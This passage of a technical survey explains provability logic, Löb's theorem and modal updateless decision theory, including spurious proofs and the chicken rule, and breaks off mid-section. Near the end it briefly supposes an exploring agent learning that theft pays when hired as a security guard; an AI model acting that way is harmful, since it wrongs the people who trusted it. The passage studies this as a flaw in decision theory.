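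The agent needs a way to record "I do not believe p" before it knows which worlds are possible. A pair (N, C) cannot express this, because the belief states without p include some with q and some with ¬q, and the only pair that covers them all is the one that excludes nothing. Vanbesien and colleagues replace pairs with finer approximations, which they call flowers, that can have several upper bounds. The agent can then record that it does not believe p, derive q and then derive ¬r. Finer approximations generally take more computation, so Vanbesien and colleagues suggest starting with a coarse one and refining it until it settles the questions that matter.

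## Provability logic and what a formal theory proves about its own proofs

In the logics so far, L refers to the agent's final conclusions, which a new premise can change. Provability logic instead studies a fixed theory, Peano arithmetic (PA), which is the standard axiom system for the natural numbers. The operator □ means "PA proves". If we define a sentence by claims about its own provability, the definition always has exactly one solution. That solution may be true without being provable, whereas an agent in Moore's or Reiter's logic believes everything that follows from its rules and its own lack of beliefs.

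### How arithmetic refers to proofs

PA is a theory about numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to make it refer to proofs. We give every formula and proof a code number. We can then calculate whether a given number codes a correct proof of p, and □p is the arithmetical statement that some number codes such a proof.

This makes □p easier to establish than ¬□p. If p has a proof, checking that proof's code is enough to prove □p in PA. If p has no proof, checking numbers one by one never shows this, because there is always another number to check.

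In the 1950s the logician Martin Löb stated three conditions on provability in PA, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives as follows:

1. If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
2. PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. PA proves □A → □□A.

The first condition resembles positive introspection in Moore's logic, but nothing on the list resembles negative introspection.

The modal logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, turns these facts into a system of its own. Its axioms are the propositional tautologies, the second condition, and Löb's axiom:

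□(□A → A) → □A

GL has two rules. We may infer B from A and A → B, and if A is a theorem of GL, so is □A. The third condition follows from the rest. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence we get by replacing the formula's letters with sentences. An algorithm can decide whether GL proves a given formula, although no algorithm can decide in general whether PA proves a given sentence.

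### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked what we can conclude about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. Löb answered three years later with a more general theorem: if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

The proof uses Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property that arithmetic can express, the lemma provides a sentence B that PA proves equivalent to "B has this property". Here the property is "if this sentence is provable, then A". Suppose that PA proves □A → A. Then it also proves each of these lines:

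1. B ↔ (□B → A), by the diagonal lemma
2. □B → □(□B → A), from line 1 by the first two conditions
3. □B → (□□B → □A), from line 2 by the second condition
4. □B → □□B, by the third condition
5. □B → □A, from lines 3 and 4
6. □B → A, from line 5 and the assumption □A → A
7. B, from lines 1 and 6
8. □B, from line 7 by the first condition
9. A, from lines 6 and 8

Everything PA proves is true, so □A → A is true for every A. But PA can prove this conditional only when it can prove A. If A is the contradiction ⊥, the conditional is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which means that PA is consistent. PA can therefore prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

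### Definitions with exactly one solution

Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the fixed-point theorem of GL in 1975. Suppose that p occurs in a formula A(p) only inside the scope of □. Then there is a formula B that does not contain p, contains no letters that were not already in A(p), and satisfies

GL ⊢ B ↔ A(B)

where ⊢ means "proves". If C is another solution, GL proves B ↔ C. The restriction to occurrences inside □ is essential, since every sentence solves p ↔ p and none solves p ↔ ¬p.

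As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, the theorem means that "self-reference is not really necessary". Take the equation p ↔ □(p → q), and let p be "I take the left-hand door" and q "I end up outside". An agent with this rule takes the door exactly if PA proves that it ends up outside if it takes the door. The solution is □q, so the agent takes the door exactly if PA proves that it ends up outside. To check this, put □q for p, which gives □q ↔ □(□q → q). The direction from left to right holds because q implies □q → q, and the other direction is Löb's axiom. (The next section is about decision procedures of this general kind.)

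Possible-worlds models show why there cannot be two solutions. In such a model, □A is true at a world if A is true at every world accessible from it. Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that the theorems of GL are exactly the formulas that are true at every world in all finite trees where each world has access to its descendants but not to itself. If a formula contains no sentence letters, its truth value at a world depends only on how many levels lie below it, so we can replace the tree with a single column. Level 0 has access to nothing, level 1 to level 0, level 2 to levels 0 and 1, and so on.

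If p occurs only inside □, its value at each level depends only on its values at lower levels, so we can start at level 0 and work upwards without guessing. Moore's and Reiter's agents have to guess because their equations have no such starting point.

### The three test rules as equations

A one-way rule like ¬□p → p is too weak to fix a solution here, because any provable sentence, such as 0 = 0, satisfies it. But an agent's program also determines what happens when the condition fails. If the program takes the left-hand door exactly when a condition holds, p is equivalent to that condition, so the test rules become biconditionals.

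| Level | □⊥ | p, if p ↔ □p | p, if p ↔ ¬□p | p and q, if p ↔ ¬□q and q ↔ ¬□p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false | both false |
| 1 | false | true | true | both true |
| 2 and above | false | true | true | both true |

At level 0, □A is true for every formula A, even ⊥, because there are no accessible worlds where A could fail. PA proves a sentence of this kind if it is true at every level. The sentence is in fact true if it is true at all sufficiently high levels.

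The self-supporting rule becomes p ↔ □p, which is Henkin's sentence. PA proves □p → p, so by Löb's theorem it proves p, and the agent takes the left-hand door. Reiter's agent never derives p from this rule, and Moore's may believe it or not. The nine-line proof does not assume p at any point. It gets to p through the auxiliary sentence B, for which the other logics have no counterpart. (Programs can use the same theorem to cooperate with each other, as a later section explains.)

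The self-defeating rule becomes p ↔ ¬□p, and its solution is ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. Suppose PA proves p. By the third condition, it also proves □p. Since p implies ¬□p, PA proves ¬□p as well. It therefore proves a contradiction, so □p implies □⊥. The converse holds because everything follows from a contradiction. Hence ¬□p, and therefore p, is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

PA is consistent, so p is true, and the agent takes the door because PA does not prove that it will. Adding ¬□⊥ to PA as an axiom makes p provable in the stronger theory. This causes no paradox, because □p still refers to provability in PA. If L replaced □, the new proof would count as a derivation by the agent and would remove the reason for p.

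For the two-way pair, p ↔ ¬□q and q ↔ ¬□p, substituting the second equation into the first gives p ↔ ¬□¬□p. The solution is again ¬□⊥, and by symmetry q has the same solution. Both sentences are true, and PA proves neither. A program with these two equations therefore takes both doors, if it is possible to take both. There is no solution in GL where it takes only one, because the equations treat p and q alike and have only one solution.

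The staged procedure in the first section alternated forever on this pair because each stage depended only on the previous one. In the table, each level depends on all the lower ones. Since q is false at level 0, □q is false at every higher level, and the alternation stops after one step.

If we replace □ with L, the same biconditionals have, in order, two expansions, none and two in Moore's logic, as the one-way rules did. Moore's agent cannot settle on believing neither p nor q, because it would notice that it lacks both beliefs and then derive both p and q. PA proves neither p nor q, but it cannot derive them in this way because it cannot prove ¬□p or ¬□q.

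### Why Löb's axiom conflicts with negative introspection

Since L and □ both stand for some kind of derivability, one might try to give L the axioms of GL as well as Moore's two introspection conditions. No consistent belief set can satisfy all of them. Let T be a consistent belief set with both kinds of introspection, and suppose that it contains Löb's axiom for L:

1. T does not contain ⊥, because T is consistent.
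2. T contains ¬L⊥, by negative introspection.
3. T contains L¬L⊥, by positive introspection.
4. T contains L(L⊥ → ⊥) → L⊥, which is Löb's axiom for ⊥.
5. L⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬L⊥, so T contains L⊥.
6. Lines 2 and 5 contradict each other.

The same argument works inside a modal logic. Axiom 5 gives ¬L⊥ → L¬L⊥, and Löb's axiom gives L¬L⊥ → L⊥. Together they yield ¬L⊥ → L⊥, which is equivalent to L⊥. A logic with both axioms therefore proves that the agent believes a contradiction.

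Moore's agent always believes that it is consistent, and this belief is true if its belief set is consistent. This does not violate Gödel's theorem, because the theorem depends on the diagonal lemma, which Moore's propositional language lacks. Sentences that refer to their own derivability therefore occur only if someone adds them as premises.

Adding the sentence from Löb's proof to the self-supporting rule shows the difference. The premises are now Lp → p and b ↔ (Lb → p). If the agent does not believe b, then Lb is false, so Lb → p holds and the agent derives b. It must therefore believe b, which makes b equivalent to p. It can then derive b only from p, and p only from Lp, so the one remaining expansion contains both p and b. Moore's logic thus gives the same result as Löb's theorem for this theory, once we add as a premise the equivalence that arithmetic can prove.

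An agent that can refer to its own sentences by code numbers cannot avoid such sentences, because the diagonal lemma gives it a sentence equivalent to its own absence from the belief set. This equivalence is the biconditional form of the self-defeating rule, and no consistent belief set with full introspection can contain it. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, describes this as the general difficulty with introspective agents, because self-reference makes a theory expressive enough for introspective reasoning prone to inconsistency. An agent that reasons in full arithmetic about its own conclusions must therefore give up some introspection, as PA does, or apply introspection only to certain sentences.

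### Doyle's withdrawn conjecture

In 1980 Jon Doyle conjectured that the theorems of GL, which the philosopher George Boolos called G, were the right axioms for L to add to the weak logic he had developed with McDermott. The idea was natural because nonmonotonic logic is about provability, so it should reduce to the logic of ordinary provability when we ignore its nonmonotonic part.

In *Non-Monotonic Logic and System G*, Doyle (1981) withdrew the conjecture after questions from Robert Moore and Richard Stallman helped him see that it was wrong. GL describes what follows from one fixed set of axioms, those of PA, whereas nonmonotonic logic has to describe what follows from varying sets of axioms and assumptions. Doyle still thought the weak logic needed strengthening, but not with principles about provability from a fixed set of axioms.

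Replacing L with □ fails in the alarm example. When the agent learns that the alarm has gone off, the condition ¬L alarm becomes false, but ¬□alarm would stay true because adding an axiom to the agent's theory does not change what PA proves. □ always refers to provability in PA, whereas the reference of L depends on the agent's current theory, which is why Moore compares it to "I" and "now".

Doyle's claim that GL exactly describes the theorems of PA is too strong. GL captures only the general principles of provability, which are the same for many theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Solovay's result also holds for any theory that has a modest amount of induction, proves that 2ˣ exists for every number x, and proves no false existential statements of a simple kind. GL therefore doesn't determine what an agent's own premises leave underivable, which an agent with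 an "unless" rule needs to know. This is still true if, in reply to Doyle, we let □ refer to whichever of these theories the agent currently has, because GL's theorems are the same for all of them.

Doyle's note does not mention a second problem. McDermott and Doyle's scheme gives the agent ¬Lφ for every φ outside its belief set, so a consistent agent gets ¬L⊥. By Löb's axiom it then derives ¬L¬L⊥, meaning that it does not believe ¬L⊥. But it does believe ¬L⊥, so it is wrong about itself, which was Moore's complaint about the original logic. If we add McDermott's later rule that the agent may derive Lφ from φ, the agent also derives L¬L⊥, which contradicts ¬L¬L⊥, so the scheme has no consistent solution for any premises.

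### Negation as failure as unprovability

Later attempts to connect the two traditions started mostly from negation as failure in logic programming. In *Modal provability foundations for negation by failure* (1991), Gabbay proposed basing this kind of negation on modal provability. According to Simmons and Toninho's *Constructive Provability Logic* (2012), he showed that GL is a natural choice for justifying negation in logic programs if one explains the programs classically, in terms of models.

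Balbiani (1992) worked with a modal version of Clark's completion. The ordinary completion treats the rules for an atom as the only ways the atom can be true, so it turns "if" into "if and only if". The program p ← not p then becomes p ↔ ¬p, which is a contradiction. Balbiani's modal formula distinguishes being false from being unprovable. He used it to prove that negation as failure is sound and complete, and to characterize unprovability in logic programs and the semantics of stratified programs.

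If we read "not p" as ¬□p, with the □ of GL, the completion of p ← not p becomes p ↔ ¬□p, which has a solution. But p is then true without being provable, so the truths about a program no longer coincide with what the program derives.

### Provability logic for defaults

Gianni Amati, Fiora Pirri and their colleagues applied provability logic to Reiter's defaults. In *Provability Logic for Default Reasoning 2*, Amati, Gabbay and colleagues (1997) set out to connect modal provability theory with default logic. Earlier work had related extensions to modal systems, and they wanted to add the results about self-reference that go back to Gödel. Amati and Pirri had posed the underlying question in the title of a 1996 paper, *Is There a Logic of Provability for Nonmonotonic Reasoning?*

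*Definability and commonsense reasoning* (Amati, Carlucci and Pirri Ardizzone, 1997) treats nonmonotonic theories as definitions. An explicit definition gives a concept a formula that does not use the concept itself. An implicit definition only states conditions that the concept must meet, and in nonmonotonic logic these conditions depend on the rest of the theory. The paper shows that fixed-point equations generalize explicit definitions to account for this dependence, and that the fixed points can be derived within the logic.

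The equation p ↔ ¬□p shows the appeal of this idea. It defines p implicitly, and an algorithm can find the matching explicit definition, ¬□⊥. Reiter's equation E = Γ(E), by contrast, is a statement about the logic, made from outside it. In an online debate about a later paper by Amati and Pirri, *Contexts as relativized definitions*, John McCarthy asked whether one can compute the fixed point. Pirri replied, "Yes, of course."

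GL cannot reproduce Reiter's extensions in this way. If a translation puts every condition inside □, the fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one solution, but the two-way pair has two extensions and the self-defeating rule has none. A provability logic for defaults has to weaken GL or identify extensions with something other than the solutions of such equations. It would also not be the only candidate, since *Modal Interpretations of Default Logic* shows that whole families of modal nonmonotonic logics represent default reasoning accurately, and concludes that there is no single modal logic for it.

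### Proofs that depend on the absence of other proofs

Simmons and Toninho found a way to keep Löb's axiom and still let a reasoner use the fact that it cannot prove something. They begin with a small program about a graph that has an edge from a to b, where edges run in both directions and paths consist of one or more edges. The program derives a path from a to a (by way of b) but no edge from a to a. A further rule can safely conclude "noedge(a, a)" from this if the program derives all the edges and paths before checking what is missing. If the rule concluded "edge(a, a)" instead, the program would derive an edge from the lack of that edge.

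Stratification rules this out. Each half of the two-way pair is a stratified program by itself, since we can settle one atom before the other, but the two halves together are not stratified. Simmons and Toninho consider this oddity one reason why proof theorists had so far failed to account for such negation.

In their constructive provability logic, a reasoner proves sentences at worlds, and no chain of accessible worlds goes on forever. Lp holds at a world if the reasoner can prove p at every world accessible from it. For a program with two layers, the translation works as follows:

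1. Put the rules of the first layer at a world γ and those of the second at a world β, from which γ is accessible.
2. In the second layer, replace a condition Q about the first layer by LQ, and replace "not Q" by LQ → ⊥.
3. Derive everything that follows at γ.
4. Derive what follows at β, and treat the lack of a proof of Q at γ as a proof of LQ → ⊥.

The last step makes the logic nonmonotonic. If we add Q as an assumption at γ, a proof at β that relied on the absence of Q is no longer valid. The reasoner may still add assumptions at the world where it is working, but not at worlds accessible from there.

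Löb's axiom holds in this logic if accessibility is transitive, and the corresponding rule, which infers A from a proof of LA → A, holds even without transitivity. The earlier contradiction does not arise, because the reasoner has negative introspection only about worlds it has already dealt with. At β it can prove ¬L⊥, since it cannot prove ⊥ at γ. At γ, L⊥ holds trivially because no world is accessible from there. So at a third world α with access to both, the reasoner cannot prove L¬L⊥, the premise from which Löb's axiom would give L⊥.

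Simmons and Toninho verified their results with the proof assistant Agda, although they had to switch off two of its automatic checks. They proved that the usual axioms of provability logic hold in their system, but they did not find a set of axioms that yields everything provable in it. They sketch the application to logic programs for two layers of propositional rules. The sketch covers programs on which answer-set and well-founded semantics agree, and it excludes the self-defeating rule and the two-way pair.

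The self-supporting rule can take two forms in this logic. The first is p → p at a single world, which is a tautology and does not prove p. If the rule is instead Lp → p at every world, it proves p everywhere. Lp holds trivially at γ, so p holds there. Lp therefore holds at β, and so does p.

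## Decision procedures that search for proofs about themselves

An embedded decision procedure can choose by searching for proofs of sentences such as "if I take action a, the outcome is u". Proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) about the procedure's action can then affect which action it takes. Some such programs choose the worse of two options because of a valid proof. The best-known repair keeps the program's theory from proving in advance what the program will do.

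### Choosing an action by proof

Researchers in agent foundations study what it means for a program to act well inside the world it reasons about. They model this situation with two programs. The universe, U, computes an outcome, and the agent, A, computes an action. U may run A to find out what A does. If A ran U in turn, neither program would ever finish, so A proves theorems about U instead. Each program can refer to its own source code by quining, a technique that resembles Gödel's diagonal lemma.

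The model grew out of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows UDT considers what happens if its algorithm produces a certain output everywhere it runs. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one program. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal reasoning favors defection, since neither copy's action affects the other's. But the copies always act alike, so "if I cooperate, I get 2" and "if I defect, I get 1" both follow from the source code. An agent that acts on these two theorems cooperates, without having to locate its copy first.

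Modal UDT, a version that Vladimir Slepnev stated in provability logic, works as follows:

1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order.
3. If PA proves "if I take this action, this outcome results", take the action and stop.
4. If PA proves no such sentence for any outcome and action, take a default action.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent first looks for a proof that cooperating or defecting gets it 3, and finds none. It then finds a proof that cooperating gets it 2, so it cooperates. Step 3 requires a provability oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given sentence. (A later section covers agents that have to search within a time limit.)

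### From a program to a formula

*From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) explains how to translate such programs into GL. Suppose that the universe returns 10 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 if it takes action 2. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that this leads to 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Let a mean "the agent takes action 1" and o mean "the outcome is 10". PA can then prove two equivalences by inspecting the code:

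a ↔ □(a → o)

o ↔ a

Substituting the second into the first gives a ↔ □(a → a). Since a → a is a tautology, the right-hand side is provable, so PA proves that the agent takes action 1.

With more actions and outcomes, we need one letter for each and one formula for each action. The formula for an action lists the combinations of oracle answers that would make the agent take that action. The agent's formulas contain outcome letters only inside □, because A cannot run U, but the universe's formulas may contain action letters outside □, because U can run A. Once we substitute the universe's formulas into the agent's, every action letter on the right-hand side is inside □, so the fixed-point theorem of GL guarantees exactly one solution. An algorithm can compute this solution, so we can find out what an agent with an oracle would do even though nobody can build the oracle.

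### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it keeps whichever it takes. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that spends a long time searching for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take five, I get x, and if I take ten, I get y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10 and x is greater than y. The agent takes five if it finds such a proof and ten otherwise.

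Since five dollars is less than ten, we would expect the agent to find no such proof. But if it searches long enough, it always takes five. Let P be the sentence "if I take five, I get 5, and if I take ten, I get 0". The argument runs:

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of the kind it is looking for, and takes five.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
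4. The agent does not take ten, so the second half is true too, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true.
5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, which means that it proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes five.

If the agent has an oracle, its whole program reduces to a short formula. Let f mean "the agent takes five". Given how the universe pays, P is equivalent to f, and the other sentences the agent looks for, in which five pays 10, are contradictions. The agent therefore takes five exactly if PA proves that it does:

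f ↔ □f

This is the self-supporting rule in its biconditional form, and its only solution in GL makes f provable. (Moore's and Reiter's logics treat this rule differently, and the next section compares the results.)

A spurious proof is a valid proof that an action has a bad outcome, but its conclusion is true only because the agent does not take that action. PA proves "if I take ten, I get 0" and also "if I take ten, I get 10", and both are true because the agent takes five. More thought does not help the agent, because its premise is correct, and experience does not help either, because the agent never takes ten and so never sees the result.

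Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the example slightly by making ten the default and requiring a proof before the agent takes five. If the agent instead looks for any proofs about what the two actions pay, shortest first, it takes ten because the legitimate proofs are very short. But legitimate proofs get longer when the universe is harder to predict, while spurious proofs hardly do.

Slepnev gave an example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). His agent receives a proof from another program, checks it, and takes whichever action the proof shows to be best. The other program searches for a proof that the worse action is best, and by Löb's theorem it succeeds. The agent finds no error in the proof and gets 5 instead of 10. Slepnev then added a long computation to the part of the universe that pays 10. A non-spurious proof has to include the steps of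 this computation, but the spurious proof can omit them. A designer could cause the problem by accident by making an agent start with the actions likely to have short proofs.

Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the problem to comparing actions. An agent that acts as soon as it has proved "if I take a, I reach my goal" relies only on a conditional about the action it takes. Since the agent does take a, that conditional cannot be true merely because its "if" part is false. An agent that compares payoffs also relies on a conditional about an action it does not take, even if it keeps to a fallback action unless it can prove that another is better. If the fallback is taking ten, the agent may prove "if I take ten, I get 1" and switch to five, which makes the conditional true because its "if" part is now false.

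### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov suggested a remedy, and Slepnev built it into a complete agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011):

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff u such that PA proves "if I take this action, I get u".
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

The first step is called "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. The agent never has to carry it out, because everything PA proves is true. If PA proved that the agent does not take ten, the agent would take ten, and PA would have proved something false. So PA cannot prove this. PA also cannot prove two different payoffs for one action, because that would imply that the agent does not take the action. So if PA can prove an action's real payoff, the agent finds that payoff and no other.

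Slepnev applied the agent to Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a second box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. Slepnev's universe program computes the prediction by running the agent. PA can prove from the universe's code alone that taking only the second box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. The chicken rule prevents PA from proving any other payoffs, so the agent takes only the second box.

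In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) investigated whether an agent could do without the rule. Suppose an agent goes through the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order, starting with 5 for taking five and 0 for taking ten, and stores the first payoff for which PA proves the conditional. If PA proves that the agent does not take ten, it also proves every conditional about the payoff of taking ten, so the agent stores 0 for ten and takes five. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if "the agent takes five" is provable in PA, then the agent takes five. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes five, so the agent takes five.

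This argument works only if the agent knows its own search order. Otherwise PA could not prove, from the fact that a proof exists, that the agent finds it before a competing one. Benson-Tilsen proved that only one kind of search order guarantees the best available payoff whatever the payoffs are, the kind that checks the highest conceivable payoff first for every action. An agent that searches this way in effect plays chicken, because a proof that it does not take some action would make that action look as good as possible.

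Benson-Tilsen nevertheless found the rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule does not carry over easily to agents that use probabilities, because computing the expected payoff of an action that the agent is certain not to take requires dividing by zero. An agent could take any action to which it assigns probability 0, but in one framework that Benson-Tilsen discusses, this may raise the probability only to an infinitesimal.

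### Searching the best outcomes first

Modal UDT has no explicit chicken rule, but its descending search order has a similar effect. Suppose it faces the five-and-ten problem and considers taking five before taking ten. It first asks whether PA proves "if I take five, I get 10". Taking five never pays 10, so this sentence is true only if the agent takes ten. If PA does not prove it, the agent asks whether PA proves "if I take ten, I get 10", which PA does, and takes ten. With t for "the agent takes ten", we get

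t ↔ ¬□t

This is the biconditional form of the self-defeating rule, so, as in the previous section, the agent takes ten and PA cannot prove that it will. The rule leaves Moore's and Reiter's agents without a belief set, but here it protects the agent from a spurious proof. If the agent considers ten before five, PA does prove that it takes ten, and therefore that taking five would pay any amount. These spurious proofs are harmless because the agent has already found the best outcome.

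UDT loses this protection when it evaluates another program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always chooses Low, where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. UDT has to find the best action for this program. PA proves that the program does not choose Med, so it also proves "if the program chooses Med, it gets 3". If UDT considers Med before High, it returns Med as the best action. PA could not prove that an agent does not choose Med if the agent would respond to that proof by choosing Med.

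Modal UDT can go wrong even in its own case. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a universe where action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and any other action yields 5. Action 1 is better, but PA cannot prove this. Working out modal UDT's formula for two actions level by level, as in the previous section, shows that the agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where □⊥ is true. PA therefore proves "if I take action 1, I get 0", and the agent takes the other action and gets 5. PA cannot prove that the agent avoids action 1, so the proof does not depend on that claim and the chicken rule would not catch the error.

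*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a dilemma for an agent that sees a proof that it will take a certain action. An agent that goes along with such proofs is vulnerable to spurious ones, but an agent that is prepared to defy them is vulnerable to "troll bridge" problems. In the troll bridge problem, a troll destroys the bridge under the agent if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The universe with the consistency condition has the same form.

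### Stronger theories and evil problems

An agent that searches for proofs in PA with the added axiom ¬□⊥ solves the last problem, because it can prove that action 1 yields 10 and so takes action 1. The analysis stays within GL. PA with an added axiom φ proves ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ, so we only have to replace □ψ with □(φ → ψ).

The example is an instance of a general theorem. A decision problem is fair, or extensional, if the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. For every problem that GL can prove to be fair, modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent if we add to PA a true axiom describing which action leads to which outcome.

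The proof uses the descending search order. With the added axiom, the agent's theory proves that the best action leads to the best available outcome, so the search stops no later than that outcome. If it stops earlier, the agent has proved that some other action leads to an outcome at least as good, and it takes that action. Everything the theory proves is true, so the agent gets that outcome.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* strengthens the theorem. Modal UDT does at least as well as a rival procedure on a fair problem if the agent's theory proves what the rival does and what outcome it gets. A sufficiently strong consistency axiom settles every question of this kind, so the theory does not need a special axiom for each problem. The result also holds for the version with an explicit chicken rule.

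No single procedure does best on every fair problem. For any procedure, there is an "evil" problem in which the universe computes what that procedure would do in the same problem, then gives the second-best outcome to any agent that takes that action and the best outcome to any agent that takes a different one. The problem is fair because any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. The procedure itself gets the second-best outcome, while a trivial program that always takes a different action gets the best.

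This does not contradict the theorem. If modal UDT fails on its evil problem, we can add a true axiom that describes the payoffs, and the strengthened agent succeeds. But the strengthened agent is a different procedure with its own evil problem. I think evil problems are weak evidence against modal UDT in particular, because the trivial program wins only by having the right answer built in. They do show that the theorem provides no method for choosing the axiom, so someone has to know which theory is strong enough for each problem.

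The theorem also does not cover universes whose payoffs depend on what is provable about the agent. Suppose action 2 gives a middling payoff and action 1 gives the highest, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case action 1 gives the lowest. An agent that always takes action 1 gets the highest payoff. Modal UDT with PA takes action 2, because it would take action 1 only if PA proved that it does not take action 1. Using a stronger theory helps in this universe, but we can then build another whose payoffs depend on what the stronger theory proves.

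### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for proofs

When researchers first implemented modal UDT, they tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor, instead of running the agent, fills the second box if and only if PA proves that the agent takes only that box. The program's result was that the agent takes its default action, whatever that is. This contradicted a result they had already derived on a whiteboard, but they found a mistake in that derivation and then proved the program's result by hand.

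We can reproduce this with the levels from the previous section. The highest levels show what actually happens. The table assumes the agent considers taking one box before taking both.

| Level | Is the second box full? | First conditional that the agent finds provable | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | one box pays $1,001,000 | one box |
| 1 | yes | both boxes pay $1,001,000 | both boxes |
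| 2 | no | both boxes pay $1,001,000 | both boxes |
| 3 | no | one box pays $1,000,000 | one box |
| 4 and above | no | none | default |

From level 4 on, every conditional the agent could use fails at some lower level. For example, "if I take both boxes, I get $1,001,000" fails at level 2, where the agent takes both and the second box is empty. So PA proves nothing that the agent can act on. The second box is in fact empty, because PA does not prove that the agent takes only one box. The agent gets nothing if its default is to take one box and $1,000 if its default is to take both. A program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000, because PA can prove from one line of its code that it does so.

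### Other ways to ask "what if?"

The difficulties all come from using "if I take a, I get u" as an ordinary logical conditional, which is true whenever the agent does not take a. Benson-Tilsen notes that in a fair universe, the agent could instead ask what utility other programs that take a would get. This question has a correct answer for every action, and no spurious proofs arise. But the agent would no longer recognize the consequences of being one of several copies, which was the reason for using proofs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy, an agent that imagines replacing only itself treats the copy's action as fixed and defects.

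*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) proposes starting from "raw" counterfactuals, in which the imagined world is consistent. When you imagine taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, you also imagine a different past self and a predictor that responded to that self. This avoids assuming that a program returns something other than what it actually returns.

Another idea is to keep the logical conditional and filter out spurious proofs by their length. An agent without an oracle can search through proofs in order of length and take an action as soon as it finds a proof that it does not take that action. Any proof that it avoids an action must then be longer than the shortest proof of the action's payoff, so the agent finds the payoff first. However, proof length fails as a general test for spurious conditionals. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture* presents the universe with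 the consistency condition as a case where it fails.

Researchers who work with probabilities have mostly relied on ε-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability ε and learns what happens. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* calls this the counterpart of the chicken rule. In the five-and-ten problem, such an agent learns to take ten in all but a small fraction of cases. But even a rare bad action can be disastrous, and an action may have different consequences when the agent is exploring than when it acts deliberately. The online edition of *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent applying to be a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's source code and may overlook a theft that would happen only as a rare experiment. The agent could then learn that stealing pays, although the interviewer would never hire an agent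 that steals as a matter of policy.

Uncertainty about one's own action is not enough either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because a damaged agent would do many other things wrong. The probability of going right is no longer zero, but the agent's comparison of the two actions is as misleading as before.

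Disambiguative decision theory, proposed in 2025, takes as given an event for each policy the agent might follow, instead of deriving counterfactuals from proofs. Each event represents the agent's behavior being consistent with the corresponding policy. This approach avoids conditionals that are true only because the agent does something else, but the modeler has to supply the events.

Agents that search for a limited time are still vulnerable to self-fulfilling proofs, because Löb's theorem also has a bounded version. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves such a version from weaker assumptions than earlier work and uses it to show that two copies of a proof-searching program cooperate, so the self-fulfilling proof benefits both. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), which asks for an explicit bound in a standard proof system, it is still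 an open question how much longer such a proof has to be than the proof of its premise.

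## Whether a conclusion may support itself

The first difference between the logics is whether they allow a conclusion to support itself. An agent's conclusion about its own action can come true because the agent holds it. An agent that accepts such a conclusion loses money in the five-and-ten problem, but two programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma can do worse by rejecting one.

### The five-and-ten agent in each logic

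In its simplest form, the five-and-ten agent takes five if it derives P, the sentence "if I take five, I get 5, and if I take ten, I get 0", and otherwise it takes ten. Here f means "the agent takes five", and ¬f means that it takes ten. The agent knows that taking five pays 5 and taking ten pays 10, and given these payoffs P is equivalent to f. The agent therefore derives P exactly if it derives f, and its program amounts to f ↔ Lf. This is the self-supporting rule Lf → f together with ¬Lf → ¬f, which comes from the "otherwise" clause.

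In GL, where □ replaces L, Löb's theorem makes f provable and the agent takes five. The results for the other logics follow from their definitions.

In Moore's logic, if the agent guesses that it believes f, then Lf is true and it derives f. If it guesses that it does not believe f, then ¬Lf is true and it derives ¬f, so it cannot derive f. The derivations confirm the guess in both cases, so there is one belief set for each action.

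**Default logic.** The payoffs are the facts W, and the program becomes the defaults "P : / f" and ": ¬P / ¬f".

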